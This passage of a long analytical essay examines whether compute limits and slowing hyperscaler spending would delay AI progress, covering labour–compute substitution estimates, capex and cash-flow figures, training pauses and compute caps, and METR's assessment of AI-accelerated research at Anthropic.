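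R = [w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Tom Davidson works out the implications in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The table shows how much algorithmic progress could speed up with unlimited labour and no extra compute, if the two inputs have equal weights.

| σ | ρ | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2× |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4× |
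| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6× |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32× |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | 102× |
| 1 | 0 | no limit |

Sceptics cite an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, a company with an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could speed up algorithmic progress only about sixfold.

Scarce compute would seriously limit research even at σ = 1. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of 0.33 on labour, a thousand times as many researchers would do only about ten times as much research. Self-accelerating progress would also be harder to achieve. AI researchers could multiply as algorithms improved, but experimental compute would stay fixed, so the returns to research would have to exceed 3. OpenAI would meet that condition only if its algorithmic efficiency had grown more than thirtyfold a year, well above Ho's best guess of tenfold.

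Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from companies' behaviour. They collected data on wages, chip rental prices, headcounts and compute use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used much more of it per employee. From the strength of that response, they estimated a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes.

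They then changed one assumption. As models grow, useful experiments may have to grow with them. The input that matters would then be the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, which is proportional to

research compute / training compute

The price of a calculation fell over the decade, but the largest runs grew so much that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. When near-frontier experiments are the input, the estimate of σ turns negative, at −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

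Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Their headcounts also include people who do no research. Their work does show that the answer depends mainly on how large an experiment has to be.

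### How large experiments have to be

Davidson argues that limited compute is unlikely to stop an acceleration in its early stages. Estimates of σ from other industries come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also don't account for differences in workers' ability. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as the best one.

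Skilled researchers can also get more out of each experiment. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers suggested that abundant AI labour could remove subtle bugs, stop unpromising runs early and test more ideas at small scale. They thought progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast with existing compute, though they were very unsure. Davidson puts ρ between −0.2 and 0 and says the exact value makes little difference at first. But under the formula, with a thousand times the labour and equal weights, research speeds up 32-fold at ρ = 0 and only tenfold at ρ = −0.2.

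Davidson's best argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. It can also run twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs then double, so R doubles whatever the value of σ. The threshold for self-accelerating progress is therefore again a return of 1.

If experiments have to keep pace with the largest training run, better algorithms don't increase the number that can be run. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms make the largest run more powerful by the same factor as the experiments, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. There is some evidence that the size of experiments matters. Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale.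 Ideas can also fail at small scale and work at large scale. Ho suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would have been a waste of time.

In reply, Davidson points to the past ten years. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is strong evidence only if the world total is what matters. A leading company's own compute can grow almost as fast as its training runs, as OpenAI's did in 2025, so the number of near-frontier experiments it could run may hardly have changed. And if much of the measured progress came from using old ideas in larger runs, it would have continued even if research had slowed.

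The Chinese developer DeepSeek is a more direct example of researchers finding new methods with limited compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* credits it with new methods for a model's attention mechanism and for reinforcement learning. Other companies can adopt such methods too, and if a method helps two companies equally, the one with a tenth of the other's compute still has a tenth of its effective compute. DeepSeek's work shows that researchers with less compute can find valuable ideas, but it doesn't show how many more DeepSeek would have found with ten times as many people.

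Replacing human researchers with AI would also make research labour depend on compute. A commenter on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a 2025 essay by Henry Josephson, estimates that cutting a company's compute to a fifth would make algorithmic progress about 2 times slower with human researchers and about 3.5 times slower with automated research, where the company would have fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments.

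The two sides disagree less in their forecasts than in their arguments. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will at some point grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Ho, who expects strong compute bottlenecks, puts the chance of a similar amount of software progress in a year at about 15%.

### An experiment that could decide it

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare what the teams achieve. The differences in labour would have to be very large. The table shows how much research a team would do with more labour and the same compute, calculated with the general formula and Ho and Whitfill's weights.

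| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2× | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| 10 | 1.4× | 2.1× | 3.2× |
| 100 | 1.5× | 4.6× | 20× |

Doubling the labour gives almost the same result in every column, and ordinary differences between teams would hide the small contrast. A hundredfold increase would make the three cases easy to tell apart. A company couldn't hire a hundred researchers for each one it has, but it could give some teams a hundred times as many AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues suggest AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human labour in such a trial. The substitute would be imperfect, because nobody knows how many agents equal one researcher and, as METR notes, most evidence on how much AI helps is still self-reported.

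The company would then have to test the teams' ideas in training runs much larger than the teams' compute allowed. If ideas from teams with many agents and little compute still worked at that size, compute would look much less like a hard limit. If most failed, the case that near-frontier experiments are a bottleneck would be much stronger. Ho and Whitfill recommend random compute budgets and tests of whether small-scale results hold up at larger scale, but only a few companies have enough compute for tests at the frontier.

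Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. This survey would cost almost nothing and could replace the guess about labour's weight with a better estimate. It could not determine σ, because it would cover only doublings.

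## What happens to timelines if spending growth slows

Slower growth in spending would hold back AI progress because training runs and experiments both use research compute. The largest models would grow more slowly, and researchers would have less compute for testing new ideas. The length of the delay depends on when growth slows and how advanced AI is by then.

### Can companies keep paying?

Amazon and Meta had no cash left over after paying for their data centres in the September quarter of 2026, though both did a year earlier. The table compares the four largest spenders' cash from operations with their cash capex, and the difference is their free cash flow.

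| Company | Cash from operations | Cash capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $45.2bn | $78.7bn | −$33.5bn |
| Alphabet | $42.3bn | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn |
| Meta | $32.8bn | $34.9bn | −$2.1bn |
| Microsoft | $58.0bn | $39.4bn | +$18.6bn |
| All four | $178bn | $204bn | −$26bn |

Together the four companies spent about 15% more on capex than their operations brought in. Some of the shortfall is temporary, since Alphabet was building up an inventory of its own AI chips and paid a $5.2 billion European fine. The free cash flows come from 陆, and Alphabet's operating cash flow comes from EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026). For Amazon and Microsoft, operating cash flow is free cash flow plus capex.

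Capex is growing faster than revenue. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google took in about $110 billion in the quarter, 56% more than a year earlier, while the four companies' capex rose by 84%. Data centres cost money up front and earn it back over years, so a gap like this is normal during a building boom, but it can't keep widening forever. If the four companies' operations brought in $700 billion this year and 20% more each year after that, and capex grew by another 78% a year from $730 billion, they would need about $460 billion of outside money in 2027 and $1.3 trillion in 2028.

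The largest spenders are already relying more on outside money from debt, share sales and leases, according to S&P Global Ratings research summarised in Gibson (2026), *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*. The credit rating agency expects all six companies it studied, including Microsoft, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. In its models, S&P generally assumes that revenue will accelerate in 2028 and capex growth will moderate.

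An analyst at the research firm Arete estimates that the four companies will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). That estimate looks too low, because spending $730 billion this year and a trillion next year would nearly reach that total before 2028 began.

Investors have started to object to the spending. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% after its results, the largest one-day fall since the company went public, although weak advertising revenue also contributed. Meta's shares dropped too, and Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, interprets the reaction as growing wariness about data-centre spending. Investors responded better to Microsoft, which had cash to spare. The reaction has not yet made the companies cut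 their plans, but it makes outside funding more expensive just as they come to need more of it.

### Longer waits for each expansion

Growth could slow even if money remained available. Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argue in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) that larger expansions take longer to build, and that investors will want to see the returns on one expansion before paying for the next.

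| Way of getting more compute | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

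Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the time an expansion takes. They put OpenAI's compute at more than $15 billion in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a tenfold expansion takes 2.9 years. If the next one takes 3.9 years, growth falls to 1.8-fold a year, and if the one after that takes 4.9 years, it falls to 1.6-fold. By this simple calculation, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute in about 2033. Edelman and Ho's own extrapolation gives 2035, compared with around 2030 on the old trend.

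The estimate of a year per tenfold step is loose, and the paper uses eight months at one point. It also lists ways lead times could shrink. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size normally takes one to two years.

So far events have gone against Edelman and Ho's forecast. OpenAI expected to triple its spending on compute in 2026, well above the 2.2-fold trend. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, while Epoch AI now expects it by January 2028, though the two dates may refer to different stages of the project. Companies have also been less cautious than Edelman and Ho assumed. Alphabet has $924 billion of purchase commitments, which suggests it is not waiting to see how its last investment turned out.

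Physical shortages remain a problem. Intel blamed a lack of packaging, memory and other components for limiting its shipments, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026). If suppliers have to build new factories, the four-to-five-year lead time at the bottom of the table applies.

### The price of the largest training systems

Vladimir Nesov, in *Slowdown After 2028*, bases his case for a slowdown on the cost of a single training system. The largest systems of 2024 had about 100,000 H100s and cost $4–5 billion. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, planned for 2026, would cost $22–28 billion. If costs continue to rise 2.35-fold a year, a leading system will cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thinks $140 billion is borderline plausible and $770 billion is probably impossible unless AI has become a transformative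 commercial success by then.

Once funding levels off, compute grows only as fast as performance per dollar, which Nesov puts at 1.4-fold a year. The compute in training systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. At the 1.49-fold a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, that second increase would take 19 years instead of more than 22. One commenter, who models chip production and chip design separately, expects 1.56-fold a year, which would shorten it to 17 years. Another suggests that Nvidia's high profit margins will shrink, but Nesov calculates that even a 60% cut in the cost of a system would save less than three years.

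Extra compute might also improve models less than it used to, because developers are running out of text. Nesov estimated that a model trained on a $140 billion system would ideally use 1,400 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before 2023. Nesov also doubted whether reinforcement learning could create new abilities or would mostly bring out what a model had already learned. That doubt seems less justified now that scores on the ECI have risen by 14 points a year for two years.

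The fast-growth part of Nesov's forecast has held up. It implied a system equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s in 2026, and Colossus 2 is equivalent to 1.5 million. Whether funding then levels off depends on revenue. A $140 billion system paid for over five years costs $28 billion a year before electricity and staff, or about 40% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A $770 billion system would cost $154 billion a year, more than twice that revenue. Anthropic's quarterly revenue has risen about fortyfold in a year and a half, so the company could become able to afford even the larger system if its revenue kept growing at a fraction of that pace.

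People who forecast a slowdown also have to explain why earlier forecasts were too low. TrendForce nearly doubled its estimate of 2026 spending in a year, and the four largest spenders raised their combined plans by roughly $80–100 billion between January and July, as Fitzgerald records. This record is good reason to distrust a forecast of flat spending in 2028. It is weaker evidence about whether companies can pay, because forecasters made those errors while the companies could still cover most of their capex from their own cash.

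### From compute growth to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues calculated how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay longer time horizons. In their model, a system's horizon depends only on its effective compute. Algorithms improve according to the idea-production equation, with experimental compute as the only input, so adding human or AI researchers makes no difference. They also assume that companies keep splitting their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions.

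With γ for the elasticity of the horizon and λ/β for the returns to research, the steady state is

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + λ/β × growth of experimental compute)

where all growth rates are logarithmic. Because the proportions are fixed, training and experimental compute both grow as fast as research compute, and the equation becomes

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

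If γ and λ/β are constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of research compute, so halving compute growth also halves horizon growth. In this model, a compute slowdown reduces horizon growth directly through smaller training runs and indirectly through slower algorithmic progress.

The estimates of 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β give a ratio of about 0.89 between the two growth rates. For the forecast, Whitfill and colleagues instead used a ratio of about 1, based on OpenAI's record between 2018 and 2025, when its research compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. The agreement is encouraging, although the estimates of γ and λ/β are both uncertain. OpenAI's compute figures are partly guesswork, because converting dollars into operations requires assumptions about which chips the company used, what it paid and how fully it used them.

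The forecast of future compute starts from OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. It assumes that spending then keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate and that performance per dollar improves as it did from 2018 to 2025. Under these assumptions, compute follows roughly its old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
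|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

They also relaxed two assumptions. When human researchers count as an input and their numbers keep growing, halving compute growth cuts the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That calculation used a reversed weight on labour, and correcting it would bring the result closer to 50%. The second change has a much larger effect. If the elasticity falls as compute grows, which fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven.

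### Why harder milestones slip further

A slowdown affects only the progress that remains when it starts. If a milestone was due in year T, growth slows in year S, and the horizon then grows at a fraction f of its former rate, the delay is

(T − S) × (1/f − 1)

If growth falls to half its old rate, a milestone that was due one year after the slowdown began arrives a year late, and one that was due four years after arrives four years late. AI reaches a given task length at 80% reliability later than at 50%, so the slowdown delays the 80% milestone more.

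A system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours needs about 3.4 doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours. At four months per doubling, close to the pace METR has measured since 2023, that takes about 13.5 months. If compute growth halves at the start, each doubling takes eight months and the total rises to about 27. If the system's 80% horizon is only 4 hours, reaching a month at that reliability takes two more doublings, or about 5.4 in total. That takes about 21.5 months at the fast pace and 43 at the slow one. The slowdown therefore adds about 13.5 months at 50% reliability and 21.5 at 80%.

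The next table applies the proportional rule to a scenario in which capex levels off after 2027, as in the consensus forecast that Vanguard charts. It assumes that chip spending follows capex, performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, and installed compute grows 2.5-fold a year before capex levels off.

| Year | Compute bought (2026 = 1) | Growth of installed compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.1 | 2.3× |
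| 2028 | 3.1 | 1.8× |
| 2029 | 4.7 | 1.7× |
| 2030 | 7.0 | 1.6× |

If spending abruptly stopped growing after 2027, compute growth would slow over several years, because better chips would keep arriving and the early additions would be large compared with the existing stock. By the end of 2030, installed compute would have grown 11-fold, instead of the 39-fold growth expected on the old trend. If research kept a constant share of compute, time horizons would then be at the level the trend would have reached in the summer of 2029. That is a delay of only about 16 months, though it would keep growing after 2030.

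### Testing the forecast

Time horizons have already grown faster than the model predicts. Its baseline is a doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. On METR's enlarged set of tasks, horizons have grown about sevenfold a year since 2023, and faster still since 2024. Growth in research compute did not speed up to match. OpenAI's research compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025, by a rough estimate from its spending, so the model predicts slightly slower progress than before. This compares one company's compute with the whole industry's models and ignores the time it takes to train them, but these problems seem too small to explain the gap.

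If the extra growth was a one-off gain from reinforcement learning, the model's forecast of future growth may still be right. Horizons are longer than it predicted, but their growth should again follow growth in compute.

If AI has begun to speed up research, the problem is more serious, because the model assumes there is no software feedback loop. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say the forecast holds only while compute is the bottleneck. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. But O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that engineers who write and debug code several times faster still have to wait for cluster time to validate their ideas, so the constraint shifts to hardware. If that is right, a slowdown in spending would still slow progress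 once AI was doing much of the research, though perhaps by less than a strictly proportional rule implies.

Faster progress also means that a spending slowdown can delay fewer milestones. Suppose the 50% horizon is 16 hours at the end of 2026. If it doubles every four months, it reaches one month in early 2028, possibly before spending growth slows. If it doubles every seven months, it gets there at the end of 2028, when a slowdown could already have begun. The four-year delay in the forecast could therefore shrink to almost nothing without any change in the companies' budgets.

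The model also lets algorithms respond to a slowdown immediately, while in practice researchers would go on finding improvements for some time with the compute they already had. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guesses that if companies stopped adding compute and staff altogether, the pace of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. The idea-production equation gives a halving time of

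1 / (β × g)

where g is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency at the moment of the freeze. With efficiency tripling every year, returns of 0.95 and no wasted effort when researchers work in parallel (λ = 1), that is about ten months. It comes to just over two years if λ is 0.4. The commenter's guess is thus consistent with the equation if a good deal of parallel research is wasted. On the same commenter's view, a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 would become obvious in AI progress only in 2031 or 2032.

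### By about 2030 or much later

Some people draw the stronger conclusion that limits on spending mean advanced AI will either arrive by about 2030 or take much longer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Lecture slides on its opening chapter, *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024), list the relevant section as "It's this decade or bust". Carl Shulman, who has long studied the effects of advanced AI, has made a similar argument.

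Several sources of growth in effective compute can be used only once. Companies can go from million-dollar training runs to systems that cost hundreds of billions, but another increase of that size would exceed the world economy. Chip designers can switch from general-purpose to specialised processors and from precise arithmetic to faster, less precise arithmetic, but after that they have to rely on slower improvements. The field can recruit a large share of the world's best technical talent, but then few people remain to recruit. Effective compute is therefore growing by many factors of ten in a few years. If one of these tenfold increases is enough for a breakthrough, the breakthrough will probably come soon.

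The size of the delay depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose automating research requires between zero and ten more orders of magnitude of effective compute, with every value equally likely. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. After four years, at the end of 2030, it has grown by 4.7 orders of magnitude, and the chance that research has been automated is 47%. Suppose funding then levels off, so that training compute grows 1.4-fold a year and algorithmic progress slows proportionally, to 1.26-fold. Effective compute then grows only 1.76-fold a year, and the remaining 5.3 orders of magnitude take until about 2052. The chance of automating research in any one year falls from 12% to about 2.5%.

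The argument's weak premise is that the threshold lies within ten orders of magnitude, which it assumes without evidence. If the range were 30 orders of magnitude wide, the chance of a breakthrough by 2030 would be 16%, and the breakthrough would most likely come much later. The argument gives a reason to think that a year of fast scaling is more likely to bring the breakthrough than a year of slow scaling, but not that either is likely. A forecaster needs separate evidence to judge that, such as how much research current systems can already do, which would help show how close they are to the threshold.

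The "much later" estimate is also uncertain. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year after 2030 despite scarcer compute, AI would cover the remaining range by about 2039, 13 years sooner. Systems that can't automate research could also earn enough to pay for further growth, in which case the slowdown would not start when expected.

### Pausing a training run

Amodei announced a different kind of slowdown on 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

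In the AI Futures Project's modelling, delaying a training run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is a slight underestimate but expects the effect to be small because research and development continues. During the delay, Anthropic's researchers can continue their experiments, and the company can use the chips intended for the run for other work. Six weeks of progress makes the eventual run about 13% more efficient if algorithms improve threefold a year, or 30% if they improve tenfold. The new model arrives later but is better than it would have been in November, which makes up for much of the lost time. The main loss is that researchers have to wait longer for a stronger model to help them.

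The estimate covers only the delay in pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic has also moved a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety, which could slow its progress further.

Restrictions that extend to the rest of research have much larger estimated effects. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies limit capabilities research to 15% of their compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by a year. The company in their example starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research, so the cap would cut that research's compute by more than three-quarters. If the company's total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, its capabilities research would take about 19 months to regain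 its original amount of compute.

Companies could also wait before using each new model for research. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. Lifland expects that if it kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests as a possible legal requirement, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The wait applies to every new model, whereas the pause in pretraining happens once. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo expect a cap on research compute to slow progress immediately and waiting periods to have more of their effect in the long term.

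A company keeps its chips under all these measures, so it could speed up again if it dropped the measures. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for rapid progress after a restriction on training compute: the restriction has to end suddenly, and developers have to be able to largely catch up with where they would have been. A six-week delay to one training run plausibly meets both. A slowdown in spending is harder to reverse, because the chips a company would need to catch up don't exist. Investors who changed their minds would first have to pay for new data centres, and perhaps new chip factories, and then wait years for them to open.

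## When AI does part of the research

Better AI tools let a company do more research with the chips and staff it already has. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the effect as a loop. A more capable model does more of the research work, which adds to the company's research labour. The additional research yields better algorithms, which make models more capable. If this loop is strong, capability can grow faster than spending.

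Money still matters when AI does research, because AI agents and the experiments they propose both run on chips. And a speed-up lasts only if AI's help keeps growing. For example, the idea-production equation can be used with λ and β both equal to 1 and algorithms that become three times as efficient each year. If AI suddenly doubled the amount of research and then stopped improving, algorithms would at first improve twice as fast. But researchers would also use up the easier ideas sooner, and after a year the pace would be only 1.2 times the old one.

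### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence on the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

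METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company has not released. AECI scores have risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, 1.9 times as fast as before, which implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

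| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Same data, other reasonable methods | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |

The 1.4 figure is a reason for caution about the 1.9, and METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make comparisons with those developers' models misleading.

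The estimate of acceleration also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, at the model called Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Including the unreleased models makes that view hard to maintain and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. There could still have been both a jump and faster progress after it. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the data well. A jump might come from one unusually large model and wouldn't recur every year, so if there was one, less of the past year's acceleration would carry over into the next.

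In the spring, an unusually large training run seemed like a good explanation for Mythos. Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it was about five times as large. But METR, which saw Anthropic's training compute data, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. So the simplest financial explanation, that Anthropic just started scaling up its training runs faster, is probably wrong.

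### AI's part in the acceleration

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of what is sustaining the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, but thinks other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025.

Large-scale reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate for those other factors. nostalgebraist argues that each company gets one doubling of its pace from this source. nostalgebraist also says that Anthropic's change of pace is visible in the ordinary ECI, without any internal models, and looks much like OpenAI's in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. If AI research assistance had caused a separate acceleration, the industry's best models should now be improving at four times the original rate, after two doublings, and they are not. The lower figure for all developers also fits this account, since OpenAI's earlier gains are already in the baseline.

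Either a new training method or a growing contribution from AI could make benchmark scores rise twice as fast for a year, so we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right. METR had other evidence when it settled on 80%, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Some Anthropic researchers described "signs of life", early results suggesting that such contributions could come soon. METR also saw no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

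### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to tell readers when Anthropic did so. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR on how much of the acceleration comes from AI and whether a shortage of compute will soon slow it, the two findings that matter most for the argument about spending.

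The full evidence might not have settled either point. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes differences between its newest models harder to measure.

There were other limits on METR's independence. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety research. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. These are reasons for caution, but most would make METR more likely to be lenient with Anthropic than to exaggerate the acceleration. Anthropic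 has promised extra safeguards once AI speeds up its research, so it has little to gain from an outside finding that this has already happened.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it if its models improve twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2, but the private version of the same document was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"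 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### From doubled progress to tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

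The calculation starts from effective compute, the product of training compute and the gain from better algorithms. Training compute did not grow any faster than before, so algorithms had to supply the whole acceleration. If they used to account for a share s of the growth in effective compute, then doubling total growth requires them to improve

1 + 1/s

times as fast. That is 2.5 times if algorithms supplied two-thirds of the growth and 3 times if they supplied half. Cotra gives the same range, 2.5 to 3, and then widens it to 2 to 3 because the acceleration may be smaller than METR's central estimate and AI may not have caused all of it.

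To estimate the labour needed for faster algorithmic progress, Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function that gives labour and experimental compute equal weight. For a given amount of compute, research then grows with the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast would take four to nine times as much labour.

Cotra then accounts for ideas getting harder to find. At the old pace of progress, hiring and new chips offset this. At the faster pace, researchers use up ideas sooner while the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI has to make up a growing difference. Cotra puts the uplift after several months of fast progress at perhaps tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions.

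A tenfold speedup here means each researcher does everything ten times as fast, including thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. This helps more than having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way.

The step from algorithms to labour depends heavily on the weight given to labour. Greenblatt, whose formula many people in this dispute use, sets the weight at 0.55 but considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the uplift required, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

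| Weight on labour | Algorithms 2× as fast | Algorithms 2.5× as fast | Algorithms 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10× | 21× | 39× |
| 0.5 | 4× | 6.3× | 9× |
| 0.55 | 3.5× | 5.3× | 7.4× |
| 0.7 | 2.7× | 3.7× | 4.8× |

One could allow more than Cotra does for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose algorithms were becoming three times as efficient each year before the acceleration, returns to research are 1, and the faster pace has lasted four months. With equal weights, the required uplift is about 8 if algorithms have been improving twice as fast as before, and about 39 if three times as fast. A tenfold uplift is near the bottom of that range. If the calculation is right, AI is helping Anthropic's researchers enormously. If other evidence shows that AI is not helping that much, something besides AI labour must have caused much of the acceleration.

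Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models now give them an uplift of about 12. The figures match closely, but self-reports have often been inaccurate.

### Why self-reports mislead

In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some of their tasks with AI and some without. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The same slowdown is unlikely today, because the tools have improved greatly and Anthropic's staff have far more practice with them. But the trial showed that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

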